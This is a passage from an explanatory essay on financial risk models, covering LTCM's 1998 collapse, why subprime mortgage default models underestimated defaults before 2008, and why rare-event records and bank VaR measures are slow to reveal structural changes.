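The result is 1.4% with a correlation of 0.99 and 2.8% with a correlation of 0.96. A fund that searches hundreds of pairs for the closest correlations will tend to pick some that moved together partly by luck. If it measures 0.99 where the true value is 0.96, it takes twice the risk it intended, and its risk report contains the same error because it is also based on 0.99.

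Jorion adds that this method favours positions that look like nearly free profit on recent data but are bets against extreme events, much like selling insurance. In 1997, for example, LTCM sold five-year options on stock indices to buyers who were paying for protection against large price swings. The price of such options on the S&P 500 implied volatility of at least 20% a year, although the index's actual volatility had been 10–13% for several years. The Working Group also found that LTCM was less diversified than its list of trades suggested. LTCM traded in many countries, but nearly everywhere it was betting that the extra return on riskier or less easily traded assets would shrink.

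LTCM's estimates were, however, more cautious than recent history suggested. The standard deviation of the dollar swap spread had been about 12 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a year, and the fund used 15. Correlations between its trades, measured over five years, were typically 0.1 or less, and the fund used about 0.3 in its analyses. In the crisis, those correlations reached about 0.7.

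The jump in correlations explains less of the loss than one might expect. For n positions of equal size, each with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the whole portfolio is

σ × √(n + n(n − 1) × correlation)

LTCM had 13 major positions. If they had been equal in size, raising the correlation between them from 0.3 to 0.7 would have increased the portfolio's risk by 43%, and the August loss would still have been a 7-sigma event. Even perfect correlation would have raised the risk by only 68%. The individual price gaps must therefore have moved much further than LTCM had estimated, as well as moving together.

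### How imitation changes the process

MacKenzie's explanation accounts for both. LTCM returned 43% after fees in 1995 and 41% in 1996, and managers at other firms asked their traders why they couldn't do the same. In January 1998 a new fund called Convergence Asset Management raised $700 million in a month from investors LTCM had turned away. LTCM tried to hide its trades, but a bank that took one side of a trade could often guess the other. Some of its trades, such as the one between Royal Dutch and Shell shares, were well known before LTCM existed.

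At first the imitators probably helped, since their purchases closed price gaps faster. But they also made profitable gaps harder to find, as the LTCM partner Eric Rosenfeld confirmed to MacKenzie. If a gap is half as wide, a fund must borrow about twice as much to earn the same return on its capital. LTCM's return fell to 17% in 1997. Its managers wanted the higher returns of earlier years, Stulz writes, so they gave $2.7 billion back to investors and apparently kept the fund's positions the same size. That raised leverage by more than half.

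Then holders began to sell. On July 7, 1998, Salomon Brothers announced the closure of its American arbitrage desk, Meriwether's old group, and had its positions sold by traders who were not accountable for the losses. They sold quickly, which hurt every fund with similar positions. Russia's default on August 17 set off a *flight to quality*, with investors moving into the safest and most easily traded assets. LTCM had little money in Russia, but firms that had lost money there sold other holdings to meet demands for collateral. At other firms, senior managers ordered traders to close losing positions, and hedge funds sold because they expected their investors to withdraw their money.

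LTCM knew that a flight to quality could widen the price gaps it traded on, so it required investors to leave their money in for at least three years. It also expected wider gaps to attract buyers, who would keep the gaps from widening much further. By August 1998, many of the firms that might have bought already held the same positions and were selling.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an outside shock widens a gap by 10 basis points, and every point of widening causes trades that widen it by a further k points. The total widening is

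10 × (1 + k + k² + …) = 10 / (1 − k)

If wider gaps attract buyers, k is negative, and a value of −0.5 limits the total to 6.7 points. If wider gaps force a few holders to sell, k might be 0.2, for a total of 12.5. With k at 0.8 the total is 50, and at 1 or above the gap keeps widening until someone with new money buys. k depends on leveraged funds' share of the market, how much they have borrowed and how quickly their lenders demand collateral. k can rise for years without causing unusual losses, and the price record may even look calmer as imitators close small gaps faster.

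Forced sales also link unrelated prices. A fund that loses money on British swaps may sell Shell shares to raise cash, so another fund that owns Shell shares loses money too and has to sell something else. Economists call this *endogenous risk*, a term Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin helped to establish. It arises from how market participants react to prices and to one another, whereas exogenous shocks come from outside the market. Stulz observes that statistical risk models are usually built on the assumption that a firm's trades don't affect returns. That is reasonable for a small investor, but LTCM was so large in some markets that its sales moved the price.

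MacKenzie also suggests that *value at risk* limits may have added to the selling. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small stated probability, such as 1% on a given day. A trading desk that reaches its limit has to cut its positions. Jorion examined whether such rules had destabilised markets in 1998, and *VAR “not to blame” for 1998 crisis, says leading academic* (2002) quotes his conclusion that there was no evidence they had. The case for imitation doesn't depend on whether these limits added to the selling, because nervous managers and demands for collateral could have forced sales anyway.

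### Evidence for forced selling

A flight to quality alone should affect similar assets in similar ways, whoever owns them. If forced selling also moved prices, they should have moved most against the positions that LTCM and its imitators held. MacKenzie tested this with data on swap spreads.

| Country | LTCM's bet | June–July 1998 | September 1998 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Narrower spread | 41 | 64 | 23 (56%) |
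| United Kingdom | Narrower spread | 52 | 92 | 40 (77%) |
| France | Wider spread | 17 | 23 | 6 (35%) |
| Japan | Neutral overall | 34 | 41 | 7 (21%) |

The spreads widened most where LTCM had bet that they would narrow. Similarly, the volatility implied by the prices of five-year stock-index options rose by 7.1 to 9.5 percentage points on the five indices where LTCM had sold options, but by only 4.7 on Japan's Nikkei, where it had not. Price data were available for nine of LTCM's 13 major positions. MacKenzie judged the price movements in all nine consistent with forced selling, and those in five of them inconsistent with a flight to quality alone.

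These results are less decisive than they look. In percentage terms, the French spread widened more than the Japanese one, although funds closing their French positions should have limited the widening. The data came from JWM Partners, Meriwether's next fund, whose staff might have preferred an explanation that blamed imitators. Nobody knows exactly what the imitators owned, so MacKenzie used LTCM's portfolio as a stand-in for theirs. His test therefore can't separate the effect of imitation from the effect of other firms acting against LTCM.

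Those firms added heavily to LTCM's losses in September. Banks that had bought index options from LTCM feared that it would soon default, and they could claim more collateral by valuing the options highly. Unfavourable valuations of the options cost the fund about $1 billion, nearly half of that month's losses. On September 2, Meriwether's letter to investors about the August loss reached the internet within minutes. The same day, the price of hurricane bonds, which insurers use to pass on the risk of storms, fell by 20%. LTCM was known to own some of these bonds, and the likelihood of hurricanes had not risen.

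MacKenzie also compares 1998 with the aftermath of the attacks of September 11, 2001, which caused another flight to quality. JWM Partners held positions similar to LTCM's, but much smaller and with less borrowing, and it returned about zero that month. The people he interviewed guessed that other firms had perhaps a tenth as much capital in such trades as in 1998. This is consistent with crowding having turned the earlier shock into a disaster, but it is a single comparison, and JWM's lower leverage would have protected it in any case.

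The evidence makes it unlikely that a flight to quality caused all the damage. It doesn't show how much was due to imitators and how much to a run on LTCM, but LTCM could not have estimated the strength of either from the five years of data behind its correlations.

### Did risk management fail?

Stulz asks whether the loss shows any failure of risk management at all. He imagines that in January 1998 LTCM's managers could choose trades with a 99% chance of gaining 25% over the year and a 1% chance of losing 70%. The expected return is

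0.99 × 25% − 0.01 × 70% = 24.05%

If they know these odds and accept them, their risk managers have done a perfect job even if the 70% loss occurs. If the true chance of that loss is 25%, the expected return is only 1.25%, and relying on the 1% estimate would be a terrible mistake. Stulz says that no one can tell from the loss alone which probability was right. In *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (2009), Jorion agrees that even flawless risk management does not prevent large losses.

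Stulz is right that the loss doesn't prove a mistake, but it is some evidence of one. A 70% loss is 25 times as probable under the second set of odds as under the first. Four good years beforehand would favour the first set, under which they are about three times as probable. Together, the loss and the good years favour the higher risk by about 8 to 1, if the odds were the same in all five years. Someone with good reasons to trust the 1% estimate could still reasonably trust it.

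The better evidence is LTCM's own estimates, which did not allow for losses as large as a 12-sigma day or a 10.5-sigma month. Stulz counts mismeasuring known risks as one type of risk management failure. He adds that correlations may vary randomly, so a manager who understands this can still face an unexpectedly high correlation without having made a mistake. Meriwether, however, told MacKenzie that the "nature of the world had changed" and that the fund had not recognised it. Scholes has since said that LTCM's risk and leverage made its collapse far more likely than markets realised, according to *LTCM had ‘too much risk to be sustainable’ says Myron Scholes*.

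Stulz's distinction does apply to the $2.7 billion that LTCM gave back. Managers who return capital and keep their positions know that they are raising their leverage, so returning the money was a decision about how much risk to take. LTCM lost about $4.4 billion between January and September, which was 92% of the capital it had kept. If the returned money had still been in the fund, the same losses would have been 59% of its capital, and its trading partners would have had less reason to expect a default.

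### Would data from 1987 have been enough?

If the risk estimates failed because the data covered too short a period, the obvious remedy is to use a longer one. The five years of data left out the stock-market crash of October 1987, which another six years would have included.

LTCM's partners knew about the 1987 stock-market crash. Meriwether's group had traded through it, and another partner, David Mullins, had helped run the presidential inquiry into it. The fund tested its portfolio against a huge stock-market crash, an Italian default and the failure of European monetary union, and it set aside money in case lenders suddenly required more collateral. It had also traded through the sharp rises in interest rates in 1994, which caused large losses for many bond investors, and earned about 20% after fees in its first ten months.

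Adding the crash to the data might not have changed the estimates much either. Suppose an analyst has eleven years of monthly data. In 130 of the 132 months, the correlation between trades is 0.1, and in the other two it is 0.7 and price moves are six times their usual size. A single estimate from all 132 months gives a correlation of 0.31 and a standard deviation 24% above the calm level. LTCM already used a correlation of 0.3 and, for the dollar swap spread, a standard deviation 25% above the observed one.

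The analyst would do better to treat the two bad months as a separate state, like the turbulent days in the two-state portfolio. With those invented figures, LTCM's August loss would be only about 1.5 standard deviations within the crisis state. That would make such a month believable, but the analyst would still have to decide how bad the next crisis could be. In October 1987 there was no LTCM and no group of funds copying it. Interest-rate swaps were only a few years old, so some of its trades had no long record. LTCM could have learned from the 1987 crash that falling prices can force investors to sell, but not how much its competitors would have to sell in 1998.

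### How much had changed

The data behind LTCM's risk estimates did not include a flight to quality. Crowding, with many investors holding the same trades, changed the underlying process, because the same shock now forced far more selling. Japanese markets offer a rough way to separate the two effects, because LTCM had no net exposure to Japanese swap spreads and had not sold options on the Nikkei.

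If the flight to quality alone caused the 7-point rise in Japan's swap spread, and had the same effect elsewhere, forced selling caused 16 of the 23 points in the United States (70%) and 33 of the 40 in Britain (83%). Comparing percentage increases instead lowers those shares to 63% and 73%. For stock-index options, the smaller rise on the Nikkei suggests that forced selling caused about 44% of the average increase elsewhere. Swap spreads and index options together produced around two-thirds of LTCM's losses.

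These shares depend heavily on whether Japan is a fair comparison. Rumours that the American bank Lehman Brothers was about to fail could have widened American spreads more than Japanese ones without any forced selling, which would make the estimates too high. But forced selling may also have spread to Japanese markets, which would make the estimates too low. It seems reasonable to attribute about half of the movement in these prices, and perhaps more, to the process change, and most of the rest to a state that LTCM knew about but had underestimated. Its extra borrowing then turned those price movements into the loss of nearly all its capital.

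## Why mortgage models underestimated defaults before 2008

LTCM was one fund in one crisis, so nobody could measure exactly how much of its loss came from a changed process. The American mortgage crisis of 2007–2009 left separate histories for millions of loans, so economists could fit a default model to the loans of some years and measure its errors on the loans of later years. The errors were large, but economists disagree about their cause. Some think the relation between borrowers' credit data and their chance of default had changed. Others think that relation was mostly sound, and that analysts used a bad forecast of house prices.

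The dispute is mainly about *subprime* mortgages, which are broadly loans to people with recent problems in their credit history. An index tracking the safest class of securities backed by these loans fell by about 45% in the eight months from July 2007.

### From a credit score to a default rate

A default model usually starts with the borrower's *credit score* and the loan's *loan-to-value ratio*. The credit score is based on how reliably the borrower has handled past debts. The most common American score, FICO, is nearly always between 500 and 800, with higher scores for safer borrowers, and does not include income or savings. The loan-to-value ratio is the size of the loan as a percentage of the value of the house, so someone who borrows $160,000 to buy a $200,000 house has a ratio of 80%.

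An analyst takes a set of old loans, notes which ones defaulted within two years, and finds the weights on these facts that best fit the outcomes. The usual method is *logistic regression*, which turns a weighted sum z into a probability:

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, fitted a model of this kind to about 268,000 subprime loans made between 1997 and 2000. For a borrower who had fully documented income and assets, their rounded weights give

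z = 0.57 − 0.009 × credit score + 0.231 × interest rate + 0.003 × loan-to-value ratio

with further terms for the type of mortgage, which are zero in the simplest case. A borrower with a score of 600, an interest rate of 9% and a ratio of 80% has a z of about −2.5 and a 7.5% chance of default. Raising the score to 700 lowers that chance to 3.2%. Raising the loan-to-value ratio to 90% hardly matters, perhaps because lenders already charged more for such loans and the model counts the interest rate separately.

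An analyst predicts the default rate of a new pool of mortgages by applying weights estimated from past loans to each new loan and averaging the results. The equation has no term for house prices or unemployment after the loan is made, so its weights reflect whatever happened to both during the sample years.

### Why lenders stopped asking

A lender that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower stops paying. *Securitization* passes that risk to investors. The lender sells the loan, a bank pools it with thousands of others, and investors buy securities that entitle them to the borrowers' payments. The share of subprime loans that were securitized rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

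Investors who bought mortgages could see a borrower's credit score and loan-to-value ratio, which economists call *hard information*. They could not see *soft information*, such as a loan officer's impression that the applicant would soon lose her job or that the appraiser had inflated the value of the house. Since a lender could not prove these impressions to investors, it could not charge them more for a loan it had checked carefully. Rajan and colleagues argue that lenders who expected to sell their loans therefore stopped collecting soft information.

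Some invented figures show how the incentive disappears. Suppose 100 applicants have identical scores and ratios. Ninety of them have a 5% chance of default and the other ten have a 50% chance. An interview costing $1,000 per applicant would identify the ten, and each default costs whoever owns the loan $100,000. By turning the ten away, a lender that keeps all its loans spends $100,000 to prevent five expected defaults, which would have cost $500,000. If it sells 30% of its loans, chosen at random, its own saving is still $350,000. If it sells 85%, the saving drops to $75,000 and the interviews no longer pay. The lender then accepts all 100 applicants, and the expected default rate becomes

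0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%

The recorded data on each borrower look the same as before, so a model fitted to the interviewed borrowers still predicts that 5% will default. This is the Lucas critique applied to lenders, whose decisions had helped determine the model's weights.

Lenders who use soft information, which nobody can observe directly, should often charge different rates to people with the same credit score. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in subprime interest rates in 1997 and 50% by 2006. Rates also converged faster among borrowers with low scores, for whom a loan officer's judgement should matter most.

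Better credit scores might account for some of the first change. Cheaper funding is another possible explanation for rising defaults, since it could have led lenders to knowingly accept riskier borrowers. But lenders would then have charged those borrowers more, which should have widened the spread of interest rates.

### Testing the 1997–2000 model on later loans

Rajan and colleagues applied the weights from 1997–2000, unchanged, to loans from the next six years. The table shows defaults within 24 months. The predicted rates are the actual rates minus the average errors in the working paper.

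| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The model missed a quarter of the defaults on 2001 loans and three-quarters of those on 2006 loans. The error grew partly because later borrowers looked safer. The average credit score rose from 603 in 2000 to 639 in 2004, and the predicted default rate fell by half between the 2001 and 2004 loans. The measured error for 2006 loans is probably too small, because the data end in May 2008 and many of those loans had less than 24 months to default.

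If a loss of screening caused this error, a model tested before the change should predict well. As a placebo test, the economists fitted models to low-documentation loans made up to 1998 and up to 1999, then predicted defaults on similar loans made the following year. The average errors were 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points, neither distinguishable from zero. The table above exaggerates the contrast with later years because it uses forecasts up to six years ahead. When the economists refitted the model every year, the errors for low-documentation loans were 3.4 points in 2001 and 2.8 in 2002, about three times those in the placebo test. A similar test on fully documented loans gave an error near zero for 1999 but a statistically significant error of 1.8 points for 2000. The 2000 error makes the placebo result less clean, although securitization of those loans may have been further along by then.

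Predictions should also have worsened most for loans with little documentation, since hard information described those borrowers less fully. When the model was refitted each year, its error for 2006 loans was 20.1 points for this group and 9.8 points for fully documented loans. The two groups borrowed largely in the same areas, so differences in local house prices cannot easily explain the gap. However, the gap did not appear until 2003. In 2001 and 2002 the model did about equally badly on both groups, which a theory based on soft information would not predict.

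Falling house prices could also explain the errors on the last two years of loans. To test this, Rajan and colleagues added the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known at the time. They also refitted the model each year. Adding house prices reduced the average error from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 for 2006 loans. They report that about half the error remained, although the share was 59% for 2005 and 40% for 2006.

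This "half" refers to the error left after refitting. For 2006 loans, the original error was 25.5 points. Refitting the model on loans made up to 2005 cut it by about 10 points, which fits the idea of a changed relation because recent loans already reflected the change. Adding the actual later path of house prices cut the error by another 9 points, so house prices account for at least that much. The cause of the remaining 6 or so is ambiguous, since a model fitted while prices were mostly rising may underestimate the effect of falling prices on defaults.

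Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, the journal version of the study, reach the same conclusion about loans from the same period but describe the incentive slightly differently. In this version, lenders had a reason to make loans that scored well on the characteristics reported to investors, even when other facts pointed to a worse borrower. On either description, the same reported data came to indicate a different risk of default.

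### A sound relation and the wrong house prices

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, reach a different conclusion. They split the growth in foreclosures into two factors:

growth in foreclosures = sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices × change in house prices

If each 1% fall in house prices adds half a percentage point to the foreclosure rate, a 20% fall adds ten points. An analyst could underestimate that increase by misjudging how strongly foreclosures respond to prices or how far prices will fall. Gerardi and colleagues think most analysts misjudged how far prices would fall.

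House prices strongly affect defaults because they determine whether a borrower who can't make her payments can repay the loan by selling. Suppose someone owes $190,000 on a house she bought for $200,000, and she loses her job. If the price has risen by 10%, she can sell for $220,000, repay the loan and keep the difference, ignoring the costs of selling. If it has fallen by 10%, the sale raises only $180,000, and she may have to default. So while prices are rising, a lender can make many weak loans and see few defaults.

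Gerardi and colleagues found that riskier lending alone could not explain the rise in defaults. Of the loans made in 2005–2006, 9.3% defaulted within a year, compared with 4.6% of those made in 1999–2004. Lenders did take more risk, with loans that financed at least 90% of a house's value, or came with a second loan on the same house, growing from about 10% of subprime lending in 2000 to over 50% in 2006. But a model fitted to the earlier loans predicted no significant increase in defaults from the characteristics of the later ones. For a typical Californian loan, even the worst combination of characteristics the researchers tried gave a predicted default rate only about half the actual rate.

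A model based on the national subprime loan data available at the end of 2004, and given the actual path of house prices after that date, predicted that 9.3% of 2005 loans would default within three years, up from 7.9% for 2004 loans. The true increase was far larger than this 18% rise. Refinancing is one reason loan data understate the danger. When a struggling borrower refinances, the first loan counts as repaid, even if she loses the house a year later.

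Massachusetts property records avoid this problem because they follow each owner until they sell or lose the house. The records also go back to 1990 and include a serious fall in prices. However, a model fitted to the longer record gave a worse forecast than one fitted only to recent years. The model fitted to owners who bought in 1990–2004 accounted for a third of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among people who had bought with subprime loans in 2005. The model fitted to 2000–2004, when prices rose by more than 10% a year, accounted for 63%.

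The longer record included the falling prices but few buyers with subprime loans. In those data, such buyers were 3.4 times as likely to lose their homes as otherwise similar buyers. The ratio was 5.5 in the data for 2000–2004 and 7.3 when the record ran to 2007. The increase is evidence against a stable relation between subprime borrowing and home loss, although Gerardi and colleagues point out that subprime buyers may have been more sensitive to falling prices. The increase also supports Rajan and colleagues' warning that collecting data over a longer period can make a forecast worse by mixing loans from different lending regimes.

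### What Lehman Brothers expected

The best evidence for the house-price explanation comes from what analysts wrote before the crisis. In August 2005, one investment bank estimated losses on that year's subprime securities under five assumptions about house prices. Gerardi and colleagues did not name the bank, but *Mortgage-Default Research and the Recent Foreclosure Crisis* (Foote and Willen, 2017) identifies it as Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in September 2008.

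| Scenario | Assumed annual change in house prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 11% for the life of the loan pool | 15% |
| No name | 8% for the life of the loan pool | 15% |
| Base | Slowing to 5% by the end of 2005 | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then 5% | 15% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then 5% | 5% |

In the meltdown scenario, Lehman's analysts expected losses of 17.1% of the money lent. If lenders recover half of each defaulted loan, about a third of the loans would have to default to produce that loss. In July 2008, J.P. Morgan forecast losses of slightly more than 17% on a comparable set of securities. House prices then fell further than in Lehman's worst case, and by 2010 estimated losses had settled at about 23%. Lehman's figure was impressive as a *conditional forecast*, a forecast of what happens if prices fall.

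The meltdown scenario had little effect on the overall estimate because its assigned probability was only 5%. It added 0.05 × 17.1%, or about 0.9 percentage points, to the expected loss. With a probability of 50%, it would have added 8.6 percentage points. The report did not discuss what a meltdown would do, although its tables implied widespread defaults even among highly rated subprime securities.

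Other analysts also estimated defaults well without any record of a national fall in house prices. In April 2006 one bank compared price growth and late payments across American cities. In Greeley, Colorado, house prices had risen 6% since the loans were made, and 20% of borrowers were behind on their payments. In Bakersfield, California, prices had risen 87% and only 2% were behind. Gerardi and colleagues extended the bank's estimated relation to a 20% fall in prices and estimated that 35% of borrowers would be behind by May 2008. The actual figure was 37%.

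The credit rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) was the main exception. In September 2005 it assumed that house prices would fall by 30% for half the loans in a pool and by 10% for the other half, a worse average fall than in Lehman's "meltdown" scenario. It still predicted losses of only 5.8%, with no damage to any security it rated investment grade. Analysts at another bank objected at the time that their own loss estimate for the same scenario was more than twice as high. S&P underestimated how much losses would rise when prices fell, so blaming only the price forecast understates the rating agencies' responsibility.

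### Was a 5% probability reasonable?

A fall of this size was conceivable in 2005. Foote and Willen note that prices had dropped in oil-producing states such as Louisiana in the 1980s, and in California and Massachusetts around 1990. Analysts knew about these cases but tended to associate them with deep regional recessions, and few economists expected a national recession. Optimists added that average American house prices had not fallen in any full year since 1975. Analysts at one bank replied that this was true only before adjusting for inflation.

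Thirty years was also too short a record to exclude, by the rule of three, a 10% chance of a fall each year, or about 27% over three years if the years were independent. House prices tend to rise and fall in long runs, so the record contained even less information than thirty independent years would have. The absence of a fall since 1975 was therefore weak evidence that one was unlikely, though someone could reasonably have believed it. People were not immediately persuaded even when prices fell. In September 2007 one bank titled its regular note on house prices "Near bottom", and two months later the title began with "UGLY!"

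On this account, the past data did not include a national fall in house prices. Foote and Willen argue that when prices fell, borrowers behaved much as mortgage researchers expected. In Massachusetts, generally fewer than 10% of the owners who owed more than their house was worth lost it in any one year, much as in the 1990s. But those figures cover all such owners, and the argument that the relation changed is about the subprime borrowers among them.

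Looser lending may also have helped push house prices up and so made the later fall larger. If so, the fall was partly a result of changed lending, and price records from years of stricter lending were a poor basis for estimating the probability of such a fall. Gerardi and colleagues take no position on whether lending had this effect.

Falling house prices and a changed relation between loan characteristics and default each explain part of the failure. The errors on 2001–2004 loans are the best evidence for a changed relation, because house prices were still rising for nearly all of the two years after those loans were made, and adding prices to the model made little difference. Falling prices explain much more of the jump in errors on 2005 and 2006 loans. Gerardi and colleagues concede that they could not distinguish an unseen decline in lending standards from a mistake in their own model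 of how defaults respond to prices, and that no existing research had separated the two.

### Default models after private securitization collapsed

In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested default models on mortgages made from 2004 to 2016, including loans to safe borrowers and loans that banks had kept. They used logistic regression and a *random forest*, which combines the answers of many decision trees, each a series of questions about the loan. Both methods were much less accurate on loans from years other than those used to fit them, including years when private securitization, the sale of loans to private investors, had almost vanished after collapsing around 2008. This suggests that private securitization may not fully explain why default models were unreliable.

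Kiefer and Mayock attribute the underestimates to events after the loan was made. Two borrowers with credit scores of 650, one at the start of a boom and the other at the start of a slump, may be equally careful, but the second is more likely to lose her job while the value of her house is falling. They support this explanation with data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families.

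These results weaken the claim that private securitization explains why default models fail in general. They do not show that securitization was harmless before 2008, since the same kind of model can fail for different reasons at different times. Rajan and colleagues also made a narrower prediction, that models would underestimate defaults, especially for borrowers about whom the hard data were least informative. Instability in both directions after 2008 would not contradict that prediction. Lenders also kept selling mortgages after private buyers left, because they could still sell to the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so the separation between the lender and whoever bore the loss did not end completely.

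The results support Gerardi and colleagues, and Foote and Willen, more because they point to house prices and other events that a model based on the loan application leaves out. But the results also limit the sense in which those economists can call the relation sound. It may be stable once an analyst knows future house prices and job losses, but a lender deciding on an application knows neither, so for the lender the relation between a credit score and default changes from year to year. As with the peso, whether the process changed depends on which factors one counts as part of it.

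Kiefer and Mayock also tried training the models on loans from both good and bad economic conditions. This generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest. Even where mixing helps, the predictions can still be wrong in both conditions. Suppose borrowers with a certain score default at a rate of 4% in a boom and 20% in a slump. A model trained only on boom loans will predict 4%, which is 16 points too low in a slump. A model trained equally on both will predict 12%, which is 8 points too high in a boom and 8 points too low in a slump. Mixing halves the largest error, but the lender still doesn't know whether a boom or a slump comes next.

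### How small errors reached the safest securities

Investors who bought the highest-rated mortgage securities did not need an exact estimate of the default rate, because they were protected from the first losses. A pool of loans usually pays for several classes of security, called *tranches*. The junior tranches take the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after they are wiped out. According to a bank report quoted by Gerardi and colleagues, only three mortgage-security tranches rated AAA, the top rating, had ever defaulted by November 2004.

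The cushion makes the senior tranche very sensitive to errors in the assumptions. The following example is similar to the small ones that the economists Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford use to explain this. A pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and every default loses half the loan. The junior tranche absorbs losses of up to 6% of the pool, so the senior tranche loses money only if more than 12 loans default. If defaults are independent, the probability of this is about 0.15%, or 1 in 680.

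If the true default rate is instead 7%, the expected number of defaults rises only from five to seven, but the chance of more than 12 rises to 2.2%, about 15 times as high. A loss of screening could easily cause an error of two percentage points. The model used by Rajan and colleagues already underestimated the default rate on 2001 loans by 4 percentage points.

Next, keep the average at 5% but let the loans depend on the same housing market. There is a 5% chance of a slump, in which each loan has a 24% chance of default, and otherwise the chance is 4%. The average is still

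0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 5%

and the correlation between any two defaults is only 0.04. But in a slump more than 12 defaults are almost certain, so the senior tranche now has about a 5% chance of losing money.

| Assumption | Average default rate | Chance of a loss on the senior tranche |
|---|---|---|
| Independent defaults | 5% | 0.15% |
| Independent defaults, higher rate | 7% | 2.2% |
| 5% chance of a slump | 5% | 5% |
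| 20% chance of a slump | 8% | 20% |

Pooling more loans would not help in the last two cases. With a thousand loans instead of a hundred, the default rate in a slump would be even closer to 24%, and the senior tranche would still lose money in every slump. Nearly all of the tranche's risk in those cases comes from the probability of a slump, which is the number analysts in 2005 had the least data to estimate.

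Rating agencies could have asked for larger cushions in pools of loans that were more likely to default. Rajan and colleagues compared the cushion below the AAA tranches with the error of their default model for pools of 2005 and 2006 loans, and found at best a weak relation. In November 2007 S&P raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%. In the example with independent defaults, a 60% increase in the default rate, from 5% to 8%, makes a loss on the senior tranche about 38 times as likely.

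## Why past losses seldom reveal a change in time

American mortgage lending had been changing for years by November 2004, yet only three AAA mortgage tranches had ever defaulted. A record of rare losses can stay clean long after the risk has risen. Suppose the annual chance of some disaster goes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The probability of getting through the next twenty years without one is

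0.999^20 ≈ 98% at the old rate

0.99^20 ≈ 82% at the new rate

The quiet years therefore favour "no change" by a factor of only 98/82, or about 1.2. Someone who initially thought a tenfold rise was 10% likely should still think it about 8.5% likely. It would take about 330 quiet years to favour the old rate by 20 to 1.

A disaster would be stronger evidence, because it is ten times as probable in any given year at the new rate. It would raise that 10% suspicion to 53%. But at the new rate, the average wait for a disaster is a hundred years, and people usually want the estimate so that they can act before one happens.

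### Counting near misses instead

Statisticians use a *structural-break test* to check whether the numbers that describe a process, such as its event rate, differ before and after some date by more than chance would explain. If a record is divided into two equal halves and the rate has stayed the same, each event is equally likely to fall in either half, so three disasters have a 1 in 8 chance of all falling in the second half. With five disasters, the chance drops to 1 in 32, but with fewer it stays above the usual 5% threshold. If disasters happen once every 100 years on average, five of them take about 500 years.

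The same test works much better on events that happen more often. Only three of the shuttle engines' 16 serious failures came in the second half of their running time. If the failure rate had stayed constant, the chance of three or fewer of the 16 falling in that half would have been about 1%, so the engines had probably improved.

These figures assume that the statistician chose the dividing date in advance. Someone who tries many dates and reports the most uneven split will often find a very uneven one by luck. Tests that search for the date therefore require stronger evidence, which makes them even less useful for rare events.

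*Precursors* are smaller or earlier events that share causes with the disaster, such as near misses between aircraft. If one near miss in a hundred ends in disaster, the tenfold rise in the opening example would increase near misses from one every ten years to one a year. An inspector who raises the alarm after three near misses in five years would have about an 88% chance of catching the change in the first five years. If nothing had changed, the chance of a false alarm in five years would be 1.4%. An inspector who waited for a disaster would have a 5% chance of catching the change in the first five years.

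### Five banks before and after June 2007

Changes should be relatively easy to notice in bank trading, because a bank can compare a forecast with a result every day. An *exceedance* is a day when the loss is larger than the value-at-risk (VaR) estimate. With a 1% VaR, a bank should have about two and a half exceedances a year.

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examines the daily VaR estimates and trading results of five large American banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Three of the banks used *historical simulation*. This method calculates what the bank's current positions would have gained or lost on each day of a past period, and sets the VaR at the loss exceeded on only 1% of those days. The five banks used one to five years of history, about three on average. O'Brien and Szerszen date the start of the crisis to June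 2007, when three years of history went back only to the middle of 2004.

An invented example shows how slowly such an estimate adjusts. A bank's daily results follow a normal curve, and it estimates VaR from the last 750 trading days. The standard deviation suddenly rises from 1 to 3 and stays there, so the correct VaR rises from 2.3 to 7.0.

| Time since the change | VaR estimate | Share of days with a larger loss |
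|---|---|---|
| First day | 2.3 | 22% |
| One month | 2.6 | 19% |
| Three months | 3.6 | 12% |
| Six months | 4.7 | 6% |
| One year | 5.6 | 3% |

After a month, turbulent days make up less than 3% of the history, so the estimate has hardly changed. Even after a year, losses exceed the estimate three times as often as they should.

The real banks had a similar problem. The next table also includes a GARCH model, a faster-reacting alternative that O'Brien and Szerszen fitted to each bank's past trading results.

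| Bank | Exceedances before June 2007 | In the crisis, bank's own VaR | In the crisis, GARCH model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0% | 2.7% | 3.1% |

At four of the five banks, the exceedance rate over the whole period was not significantly different from 1%, because quiet years had offset the bad ones. A rate of 0.1% for three-quarters of a record and 3.7% for the rest averages 1%, so someone who checked only the total would have approved the model. A check for clustering catches the fault, since exceedances from a correct model should be scattered at random. O'Brien and Szerszen rejected random scattering at all five banks, but they could do so only because the crisis had produced exceedances to test, and there were almost none before June 2007.

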